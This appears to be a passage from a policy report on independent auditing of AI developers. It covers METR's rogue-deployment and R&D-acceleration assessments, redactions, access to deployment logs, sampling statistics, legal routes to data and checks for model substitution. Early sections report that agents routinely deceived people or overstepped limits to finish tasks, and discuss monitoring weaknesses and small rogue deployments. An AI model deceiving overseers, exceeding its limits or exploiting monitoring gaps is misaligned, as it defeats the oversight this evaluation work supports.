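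METR's *Progress Report* (2026) sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and lists the main sources for each. METR judged the agents' means from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and what the companies said about internal use. Where progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

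To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, the companies' private disclosures and its own tests. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or appear to finish, the work. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to tests of a model's inclination to misbehave, which seems right given how often models recognise such tests.

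As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring had caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. METR had unusually direct evidence about Anthropic because a METR researcher had spent several weeks testing the monitoring from inside the company. The researcher found weaknesses, but METR judged that they would be very hard for the models of the time to exploit.

METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR told its donors that its broad access had let it state this limit without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. That is a fair claim, because someone who tests only the model cannot know whether the company would notice a rogue deployment. The conclusion would soon be out of date,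 though, because METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and two of those months had passed before it published. It tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

No company had the right to approve the public report. Each received a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response to comments. METR openly acknowledged that it had let any company withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public facts. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth started and left. The option gave even the companies that stayed some bargaining power, since METR knew that an unhappy participant could leave unnoticed.

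The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves. METR noted these changes only where it considered the missing fact highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

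Avoiding comparisons probably hurts readers the most. A bank choosing a model, or an official deciding which company to inspect, wants to know whose monitoring is weakest, and cannot learn this from a verdict on four companies together. METR could reply that companies would soon stop taking part in a voluntary project that ranked them. That may well be true, but it is also a reason not to rely on voluntary projects alone.

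### How fast Anthropic improves its models

In its next large assessment, METR examined one company, Anthropic, in much more detail to find out whether AI was speeding up AI development there. If so, each model may help the company build the next one sooner, which leaves less time to find and fix problems. No test of a single model can show whether and why the company's pace changed over several years.

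From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR kept a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. The team interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

METR's list of what its evaluators saw, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes measurements from both the initial training on text and the later reinforcement learning, the computing power used for each, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up the company's work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also reviewed staffing data and employee surveys, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

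METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which let it place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

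Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, the kind a program or a language model can grade. METR said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

Part of the evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025. For each result, the last column of the table shows how many months the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate.

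| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate | Earlier progress fitted into one year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | About 23 months |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 months |
| Range under other analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | About 17 months |

The confidence interval covers uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the index, which has to put easy and hard tasks on a single scale. When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1 there would be hardly any acceleration. The benchmark data alone therefore support "probably faster" much better than "twice as fast".

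METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its older models were, which would exaggerate the later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which could make the comparison with them misleading.

In Mowshowitz's view, the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that the company made one jump, with Claude Mythos, and then continued at its old pace. He writes that someone who looks only at public models can still argue this. The unreleased models' scores also raised the estimate to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

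### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic now moves at 2.0 times its old pace, AI accounts for 0.8 of the 1.0 increase, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. This assumes that the effects of the different causes add together, which they may not.

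The 80% is a subjective guess, and METR called it substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the figure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Staff also voted with emoji in informal Slack polls on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. But it need not contradict the main estimate. Suppose that half the time between an idea and a result goes on writing code, and half on waiting for a training run that AI cannot shorten. If people write the code 12 times faster, the whole process takes

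0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.54

of the time it used to, so results arrive only about 1.85 times as fast. The even split is invented, but it shows how people can feel 12 times faster at a company that is moving about twice as fast.

METR found no obvious bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could soon change, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

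The assessment also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

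The public wording was literally true of Anthropic's central estimate, but most readers would have assumed the estimate was well below two. METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration. Readers could not have discovered this from the public report alone.

### What readers can check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's table of what it could and could not discuss shows readers roughly where the gaps are.

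| Finding | What a reader can check | What a reader must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores are rising about 1.9 times as fast | The reasoning, and the scores of released models | The scores of unreleased models |
| Training compute does not explain the change | Very little, because Anthropic treats compute figures as commercially sensitive | METR's reading of those figures |
| AI causes about 80% of the acceleration | Whether the published interviews and polls make this plausible | The hidden evidence about other causes |
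| No bottleneck is in sight | Whether public trends fit the claim | The analysis of possible bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |
| Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration | The public wording | That METR represents the private version fairly |

Readers sometimes have to trust both organisations. METR did not run the unreleased models, so the scores it analysed came from Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff had measured older models carelessly, their errors would have carried over into METR's estimate, even if everyone was honest.

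Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the benchmark argument is only the part METR was allowed to publish, and that METR has a stronger case. He may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about it. Another team might have weighed the same evidence differently. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

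Journalists cannot easily fill the gaps in a published report by asking METR's staff. Under the policy described in *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR sorts information into six levels, limits the most sensitive to the researchers directly involved, and tells staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information. Companies would be unlikely to grant access without such rules, but the rules also mean that the published report contains nearly everything outsiders will learn about what the evaluators saw.

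Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, so her attempt to use the public version is a good test of how much a reader can conclude from it. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its internal threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI was contributing much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

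Her reading that Anthropic has crossed its own threshold is reasonable, but the headline figure does not prove it. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic may have been relatively slow for part of that time, so twice its baseline pace may be less than twice its fastest pace. The threshold also concerns capabilities overall, while METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks.

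### What a conditions disclosure should contain

Readers can compare the short redaction summaries that METR attaches to its reports. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing from their review, and that METR had made minor changes after Anthropic's comments. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR wrote in the November summary that most of the best evidence was missing.

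These statements are valuable because a reader of a redacted report otherwise can't tell whether the company removed one number or half the argument. But the evaluator decides what counts as important, and the details omitted from the *Frontier Risk Report* without a note might have mattered to someone asking a different question. A fuller disclosure would include the number of redactions, the company's reason for each kind, and the conclusions that would be weaker without the hidden evidence. It would also list the requests the company refused, because documents withheld entirely don't show up as redactions.

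### Evidence or only a verdict

In her September essay, Cotra argued that outside scientists will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. Readers should be able to study the evidence and form their own view. The November report falls well short of that standard, because the disputed questions are mostly matters of interpretation.

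Cotra also argues that publication would help companies copy one another's safety methods, and adds that earlier attempts at a private exchange proved very difficult. The argument is strong for monitoring, because if Google learned exactly how Anthropic catches misbehaving agents, both companies would be safer. It is weak for research acceleration, because sharing those methods would make both companies move faster, and Cotra is worried about the speed.

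Her argument about outside scientists applies better to the November assessment. People outside the industry would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from going faster, so they may strike a different balance between safety and speed. They may also know more statistics. The gap between 1.1 and 2.9 comes largely from assumptions about how difficult the tasks are, and specialists in educational testing have worked on similar problems for decades. They might narrow the range if they had the underlying scores.

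Cotra's point that published evidence lets people judge the evaluators also applies here. To its credit, METR's team disagreed internally, but outsiders cannot tell whether the majority or the minority interpreted the unpublished evidence better.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. But he said that Anthropic had commercial reasons for withholding the details, and that rival developers might use them to speed up their own work. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, since anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast should hesitate to publish details that could speed it up. Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace in September.

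Anthropic decides what is too dangerous to publish, but it also profits from keeping that information secret. Its motives are hard to judge from outside. It was about to go public, and some investors may have been pleased to learn that its models were improving twice as fast, so the redactions may have hidden nothing embarrassing.

Distinguishing rates from methods would help in deciding what to withhold. A competitor learns little about how to train a model from the fact that Anthropic's scores are rising 1.9 times as fast, but it could learn a lot from a description of the experiments behind the rise. Anthropic can therefore reasonably withhold the description, but it would need a special reason to withhold the rate. Some evidence falls in between, such as an analysis showing that data will not run short next year, which contains no method but could help a competitor decide where to spend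 its money. Outsiders cannot see which kind of evidence Anthropic removed, so someone with access has to check.

### Showing the evidence to fewer people

Companies can show evidence to selected people without publishing it. A machine-written summary, *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, describes a proposal to share information with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledged that disclosure could leak competitive information and discourage developers from looking for risks.

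The developer's own board should always receive the full report, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will for Transluce's work there, because trade secrets are no reason to withhold findings from a company's directors. Directors can order changes immediately. But most boards have duties to the company, and a board need not tell anyone outside about an alarming report.

In November 2026 Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. The company's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, saying the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers (White, 2026). She accepted that withholding it made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

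Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to a committee in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This limited point is sound, because White had given no reason why a confidential reading would help a competitor. Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, but it could address this by letting members read the report in a secure room. The committee would also need advisers able to judge the evidence, perhaps from the UK AI Security Institute, with which Anthropic already works. In the United States, Mowshowitz has endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company.

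Another qualified evaluator would answer a narrower question at less risk by reading the full report and the hidden evidence, then publishing a short opinion on whether the redactions were justified and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. METR already does this for documents that Anthropic writes. Anthropic gave METR its unredacted sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR commented on both the redactions and the reasoning in *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

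Another team could do the same for METR's November assessment. One more group would then know the secrets, but the public would learn whether they also arrived at roughly two from evidence with several plausible readings. The team would have to be independent of both METR and Anthropic, which is not easy in such a small field.

Delayed release suits secrets that lose their value over time. If Anthropic really is progressing twice as fast as before, its training methods should go out of date sooner, and a redaction that protects them could expire sooner too. But evidence about the models of October 2026 would still arrive too late to help anyone decide whether to slow down that winter. Readers could use it to check whether METR had judged the evidence well, which they need to know before they trust its next report. A contract that makes redactions expire should also require the evaluator to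 announce any that the company extends.

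## Checking records of real use held by developers, customers and users

A company's internal files show how it builds and monitors its models, but the evidence of what those models do for users is mostly in deployment logs.

### What logs add to tests, and who holds them

A tester has to guess how people will use a model, and the guess can be badly wrong. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a Stanford lab analysed Claude conversations from spring 2026 and found that more than half involved handing over work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly gave AI work with little at stake, so tests based on it would have concentrated on the wrong tasks.

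Logs also show how often something happens among real users, and they can reveal problems nobody thought to test for. Anthropic gave the second point as a reason for building its log-analysis tool, since evaluations and red-teaming depend on knowing in advance what to look for. Evaluation awareness is also less of a problem, because real tasks give a model fewer signs that it is being tested. But a log usually ends when the conversation does, so it seldom shows what the user did next.

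The developer usually keeps the logs of its own apps. If a customer reaches the model through a cloud provider, the provider may keep the logs instead, and the developer can see them only if the contract allows it. With zero data retention, the enterprise customer may have the only full copy. Even when the developer retains logs, it may argue that business customers' logs are not its to hand over. OpenAI told a US court that it does not possess or control the logs of ChatGPT's enterprise version, according to News Plaintiffs (2026), a court filing by The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI over copyright. Individual users can usually download their own histories.

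Developers, customers and users hold different records of the same interaction. A user's download contains what the user typed and saw. A customer's log may also include the documents the model read and the tools it used, and the developer's may add the raw chain of thought and any alerts from safety software. An investigator may need all three to find out why a model did something.

Outsiders can examine these records in several ways, and in each of them somebody has to choose which conversations to include.

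| Method | Who chooses the sample | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries the developer publishes | The developer | Individual conversations, rare cases, and questions the developer did not ask |
| Queries the developer runs for an outsider | The outsider writes the questions, and the developer draws the sample | Individual conversations, rare cases, and whatever the developer removes |
| A sample that outsiders read in confidence | The outsider, if the contract allows it | The public's chance to check the reading |
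| Conversations donated by users | The users | Whatever people prefer to hide, and the developer's internal records |
| A customer's own monitoring | The customer | Everything outside its own business |
| Disclosure ordered by a court | The two sides and the judge | Deleted conversations, redacted passages, and often years |

### Summaries and queries run by the developer

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) introduced Anthropic's tool for studying millions of conversations without staff reading them. One language model extracts a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out personal details. A second turns the descriptions into numbers so that software can group similar ones. A third writes a summary of each group, and a fourth grades the summary for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information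 from such summaries, adds that the system discards small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations.

In its Economic Index, Anthropic publishes figures on Claude's use by occupation and US state. Microsoft has also allowed research on logs from its assistant, Bing Copilot. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed these conversations and reported only figures that covered more than 200 users. Readers of such studies see results only for questions the company approved.

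In 2026 Anthropic used Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights, to run studies with questions written by the Stanford lab, a lab at Oxford and METR. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Claude answered questions such as "does the assistant push back on the user at any point?" for every conversation, and the outside researchers received only totals and descriptions of groups of conversations. They could publish findings that were inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) says the company could review their work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and content that could help with misuse.

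Nobody outside Anthropic could read the conversations, so badly worded questions were hard to catch. If researchers ask Claude to criticise every conversation, it will find a fault even where there is none, and the results will exaggerate how often things go wrong. Researchers looking for harm should at least let the model answer "nothing notable". To catch badly worded questions, the partners first tried them on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read. But people use chatbots more casually in WildChat, and some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's real traffic. Anthropic threw out all the answers to one of Oxford's questions for this reason.

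Anthropic's omissions were the larger loss for someone checking a safety claim. The studies covered only consumer accounts, with no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers. Anthropic's staff also had the final say on what to share. In addition to the discarded Oxford question, they removed or redacted between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mainly where a description revealed how users had got past the safeguards. Publishing working attack methods would be reckless, but an evaluator needs those descriptions to check whether the safeguards hold. Anthropic could show them to a vetted evaluator in confidence.

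Discarding small groups protects privacy but also hides rare harms. With a minimum of 50 conversations per group, a kind of harm that appeared in 49 of 250,000 conversations would be left out of the results, even though that rate implies about 2,000 cases in every ten million. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum number of users substantially, which will hide more of these harms.

### What a random sample can rule out

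Evaluators can avoid this problem by reading the conversations themselves, on the developer's premises and under a confidentiality agreement. They should also choose which conversations they read. For example, the developer could number every conversation from a given month, and the evaluators could pick numbers at random. This works only if the list is complete, which has to be proved separately.

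Suppose they read 3,000 conversations out of ten million and find nothing harmful. If the true share of harmful conversations is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^3000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If more than 0.1% of the conversations were harmful, a sample of this size would include at least one harmful conversation more than 95% of the time. But 0.1% of ten million conversations is 10,000, so a sample with no harmful conversations is still compatible with up to 10,000 in the full set.

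The calculation assumes that the reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they, or the software they use, recognise only 60%, the sample limits the share of *recognisable* cases to 0.1%, and the bound on all cases is

0.1% ÷ 0.6 ≈ 0.17%, or about 16,700 in ten million.

The table gives the bounds for larger samples that also turn up nothing.

| Conversations checked | Bound if reviewers recognise every case | Bound if they recognise 60% | Possible cases in ten million at 60% |
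|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% | 16,700 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.017% | 1,670 |
| 250,000 | 0.0012% | 0.002% | 200 |

Anthropic's pilot samples were as large as the one in the last row, but their results did not support the same bound, because a harm missing from the results may still have been in the sample, in a group too small to report.

Whether a bound is good enough depends on the harm. A developer could reasonably accept 1,670 rude answers in ten million conversations, but the same number of successful requests for help with a biological weapon would be a disaster.

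### Searching for rare events

Suppose that 20 of the ten million conversations gave someone serious help with a violent attack. A random sample of 3,000 would have a 0.6% chance of including at least one of them. The evaluators would have to read about 1.5 million conversations to have a 95% chance of finding one.

A targeted search is far more likely to find real cases. Suppose a filter catches 16 of the 20 real cases and also flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations, or about 10,000. If the evaluators read a random 3,000 of the flagged conversations, they have a 99.7% chance of finding at least one real case, assuming they recognise it. If they read all the flagged conversations, they should find all 16.

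The evaluators' search will not find the four conversations the filter missed. A random sample of unflagged conversations would help only if the filter missed thousands, so the evaluators also need to test the filter on planted conversations and known past cases. If the developer wrote the filter, it finds only what the developer thought of, so outsiders should add their own searches, starting from police reports, victims' complaints or accounts the developer has banned. They should search by account as well as by conversation, to catch attacks that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces.

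The copyright lawsuit gives an example of a rare event. OpenAI (2025) told the court that only 0.001% to 0.006% of a sample of 20 million conversations could support the publishers' claim that ChatGPT repeats their articles word for word. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but even this range amounts to 200 to 1,200 conversations. A random sample of 3,000 would have had a 3% to 16% chance of including at least one of them.

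### Conversations that users donate

Users can supply logs without the developer's permission. For WildChat, people let researchers publish their conversations in return for free use of a chatbot. More recent studies pay people for their existing chat histories. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini conversations that volunteers shared through a data company, Measure Protocol. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), people recruited through the online work platform Clickworker gave researchers their ChatGPT histories and answered a survey, and some added their Google and YouTube records.

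When users donate their conversations, researchers can compare several companies' models and ask the donors what happened afterward. Someone studying bad medical advice, for example, could find out which donors followed it.

But people choose whether to donate their conversations, and those who used a chatbot to plan a fraud won't offer researchers the transcript. The 0.1% bound therefore does not apply to 3,000 donated conversations, even if none of them shows a problem. Researchers can adjust for donors being younger or better educated than the average user, but not for people withholding conversations they want to hide. Donated conversations are better for proving that a problem exists than for showing that it is rare.

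### Logs that a court orders a developer to hand over

A court can give outsiders records that a developer would never share voluntarily, but the copyright case shows how slow and incomplete this can be. The publishers asked for 120 million of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI had kept, and accepted its offer of 20 million. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search that sample by keyword and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026, as National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) recounts.

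Judge Wang held that conversations without any copied articles were also relevant, because they bear on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. An evaluator needs ordinary conversations because without them nobody can calculate how common harmful ones are. A keyword search would also miss harmful conversations whose wording the searcher did not expect.

According to News Plaintiffs, OpenAI handed over the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions, over 1,000 per conversation. The filing quotes Judge Wang calling the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January, about 20 months after the publishers first asked for logs.

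The publishers also allege that OpenAI replaced roughly a tenth of the conversations in the agreed sample, and that over a million of these were replaced because OpenAI had kept deleting logs. They say the replacements made the sample less representative, and in July they asked the court to penalise OpenAI. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (Associated Press, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026), and in August it accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026).

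Whoever is right, deletion can distort a sample even when nobody intends it, because people are more likely to delete conversations they want to hide. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful, and users delete half of the harmful ones but only 5% of conversations overall. An evaluator who samples the rest will find a rate of about 0.053%, roughly half the true figure. News Plaintiffs quote OpenAI as saying that it keeps conversations for 30 days after someone marks them for deletion. An investigator should therefore ask a developer to preserve records within days of learning about a problem.

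A developer may also understate how easily it can search its logs. The publishers say OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not search its logs for particular articles, although it had already built tools to do so. They base this on the sworn testimony of an OpenAI employee whom the court ordered to appear a second time. An evaluator working under a voluntary agreement cannot compel testimony, and would do well to ask engineers as well as lawyers what searches are possible.

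In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). When a developer adds a safeguard, evaluators could similarly ask for logs from before and after the change. They could then check whether the harmful answers it was meant to prevent became rarer in real use, as long as they allowed for other changes, such as a new model released in the same month.

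### What an enterprise customer can check

An enterprise customer has less evidence than the developer but needs nobody's permission to examine it.

| Check | What the customer learns | What it cannot learn this way |
|---|---|---|
| Reading its own logs | What the model did in its business | Whether other customers had the same trouble |
| Repeating its tests after a model update | Whether the model became worse at those tasks | Why it changed, or how it does on other tasks |
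| Using audit rights in its contract | Usually, how the developer protects and handles its data | Usually, anything about training, model internals or other customers |
| Reading a security certificate | That an auditor examined certain controls at a certain time | Whether the model itself is safe |

Customers can repeat tests cheaply and as often as they like. Suppose a bank keeps 500 questions from its own work with known answers. The old model gets 10 wrong and the new one gets 22 wrong. The bank should look at which answers changed. If the new model fails 18 questions that the old one got right, and gets 6 right that the old one failed, 18 of the 24 changes are for the worse. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so the bank has good reason to delay the update. It should also run the test between updates, because a developer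 can alter the safeguards around a model without changing its name.

Several banks could run the same checks and share only the totals. If ten banks each reviewed 3,000 random conversations and found no case of one client's data reaching another, the upper bound on the rate of such leaks would fall from 0.1% for a single bank to 0.01% for the group, provided the banks handled similar numbers of conversations. The result would not cover hospitals, or consumers using the developer's own app.

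Audit rights depend on the customer's bargaining power and on the law. EU data protection law requires a company that processes personal data on a customer's behalf to let the customer audit that work. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has also required financial firms' contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions to give the firm, an auditor it appoints and its regulator rights of access, inspection and audit. The two sides can agree on other forms of assurance if an inspection would affect other customers' rights. A bank could probably rely on these rules if it uses a model to approve loans, but probably not if it uses the model only to draft advertisements.

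The rules were written for banks that depend on outside computing services, and they fit some safety claims better than others. An auditor acting for a bank could check who at the developer can read the bank's prompts and whether a promised alert system works. The auditor would have a much weaker case for examining how the developer trained the model or reading the records of an incident at another bank.

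Certificates are even narrower. A SOC 2 report, which many software buyers ask for, gives an accountant's opinion on controls such as who can log in and how the company handles security incidents. ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, covers how an organisation identifies and handles AI risks. Neither tests the model's answers, so a company can hold both and still sell a model that gives dangerous advice.

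The contract should also settle who keeps the logs. If a hospital buys zero data retention and stores nothing itself, it protects its patients' privacy but can never investigate a bad answer. It would be better for the hospital to keep its own encrypted logs for a fixed period, along with the model version and the instructions the model was given. The hospital would still need an auditor to check whether the developer had deleted its own copy.

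### Researchers' legal rights in the European Union

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from very large online platforms and search engines. On 31 August 2026 the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine because OpenAI had declared at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so as of early December 2026 researchers cannot yet use Article 40 to get ChatGPT's data.

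From January, researchers will have two ways to get data about ChatGPT, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study "systemic risks", such as harm to minors, public health or elections, and to judge whether the company's remedies work. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, can collect publicly accessible data from the service. This public data is much less useful for a chatbot than for a social network, since most people's conversations with ChatGPT are private.

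It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the first route covers. The designation rests on the search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. That reading seems sensible, because a teenager can get dangerous advice from the same chat window whether or not the model searches the web. If regulators reject it, researchers could see how ChatGPT chooses news sources but not how it answers someone in distress.

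The law is also poorly suited to investigating some dangers. A researcher could plausibly ask how often ChatGPT gives minors harmful advice, but a request for records of AI agents sabotaging software inside OpenAI would be much harder to connect to a search engine. And the August decision gives nobody a right to the logs of Claude or other chatbots. The law can still be used to study AI features. In an early example, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to examine whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites.

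### Privacy objections

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) calls conversation logs "intrinsically difficult to anonymize", because an unusual combination of details can identify someone even after their name is removed. It recommends limiting who has access and how much data they get, rather than relying on redaction alone. This is a strong argument against publishing transcripts, but a weaker one against letting a few vetted people read some of them in a secure room.

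OpenAI (2025) objected in court that disclosure on that scale was disproportionate to the publishers' needs. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, the company also stresses that the users had nothing to do with the case. Judge Stein accepted that the users' privacy interests were sincere but found them adequately protected, because the sample was a small part of the whole, OpenAI had removed identifying details, and a court order restricted what the publishers could do with the data. He also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones are tapped. That last point is the least convincing, since a person who asks a chatbot about a divorce has not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read the question.

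News Plaintiffs (2025) replied that privacy was a pretext for withholding evidence. Judge Wang also found it odd that OpenAI had spent time and money removing identifying details from all 20 million conversations if it never meant to hand them over. But a company's users can need protection even if its reason for protecting them is selfish.

Summaries offer more privacy. To test how much, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London the results of its pilot, $1,000 of Claude credits and two weeks to try to identify users. The team identified nobody, although it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. This result is encouraging for consumer data with small groups removed, but it does not show that the same method would be safe for rare and severe cases, where the details that make a conversation important may also identify the person.

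Evaluators can protect privacy better by limiting who reads what at each stage. Software on the developer's machines can search all the logs, a few vetted people can read the conversations it flags, and the public can get totals and paraphrased examples. For a customer's confidential records, the customer's own staff can read them and report the totals. The developer doesn't need to choose the sample for any of this, because reading 3,000 conversations drawn at random intrudes on no more conversations than reading 3,000 that the developer picked.

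## Confirming that the model and records shown are the real ones

An evaluator who samples conversations at random needs a complete list to sample from, and one who tests a model needs to know that customers get the same model. The developer runs the machines and keeps the logs, so it could give evaluators a more cautious version than it sells, or remove the conversations in which its safeguards failed. An honest developer can cause the same problem by accident, for instance by leaving evaluators connected to last month's version.

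Providers also have a financial motive to make substitutions without telling customers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways to save money: switching to a smaller model at busy times, storing the weights less precisely, skipping some of the model's layers, dropping the early part of a long conversation, cutting back the model's reasoning, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. Any of these could change how the model handles a dangerous request. According to *NanoZK* (2026), which offers a cryptographic remedy, only contracts deter such substitutions today. Auditors would need technical checks to reach the higher assurance levels, which require them to rule out serious deception.

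### Comparing the answers from two interfaces

The cheapest check needs only a customer account. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so one difference between two answers proves nothing. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) therefore treats the question as a two-sample test, a statistical method for judging whether two sets of data come from the same source. In a simple version, the evaluator:

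1. sends the same prompts many times to both interfaces, for example the one set up for evaluators and the one that customers use;
2. measures how much the two sets of answers differ;
3. mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new sets and measures again, repeating this thousands of times;
4. concludes that the interfaces differ if the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones.

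Suppose the real model answers a certain question with "yes" 50% of the time and a cheaper model does so 60% of the time. The evaluator needs about 390 answers from each interface to have an 80% chance of noticing a complete swap. If the provider sends only a tenth of customers' requests to the cheaper model, customers get "yes" 51% of the time, and the evaluator needs about 39,000 from each. Using many prompts reduces both numbers, but catching the partial swap still takes roughly a hundred times as many answers. Song considers substitution undetectable from the visible text when it is rare enough.

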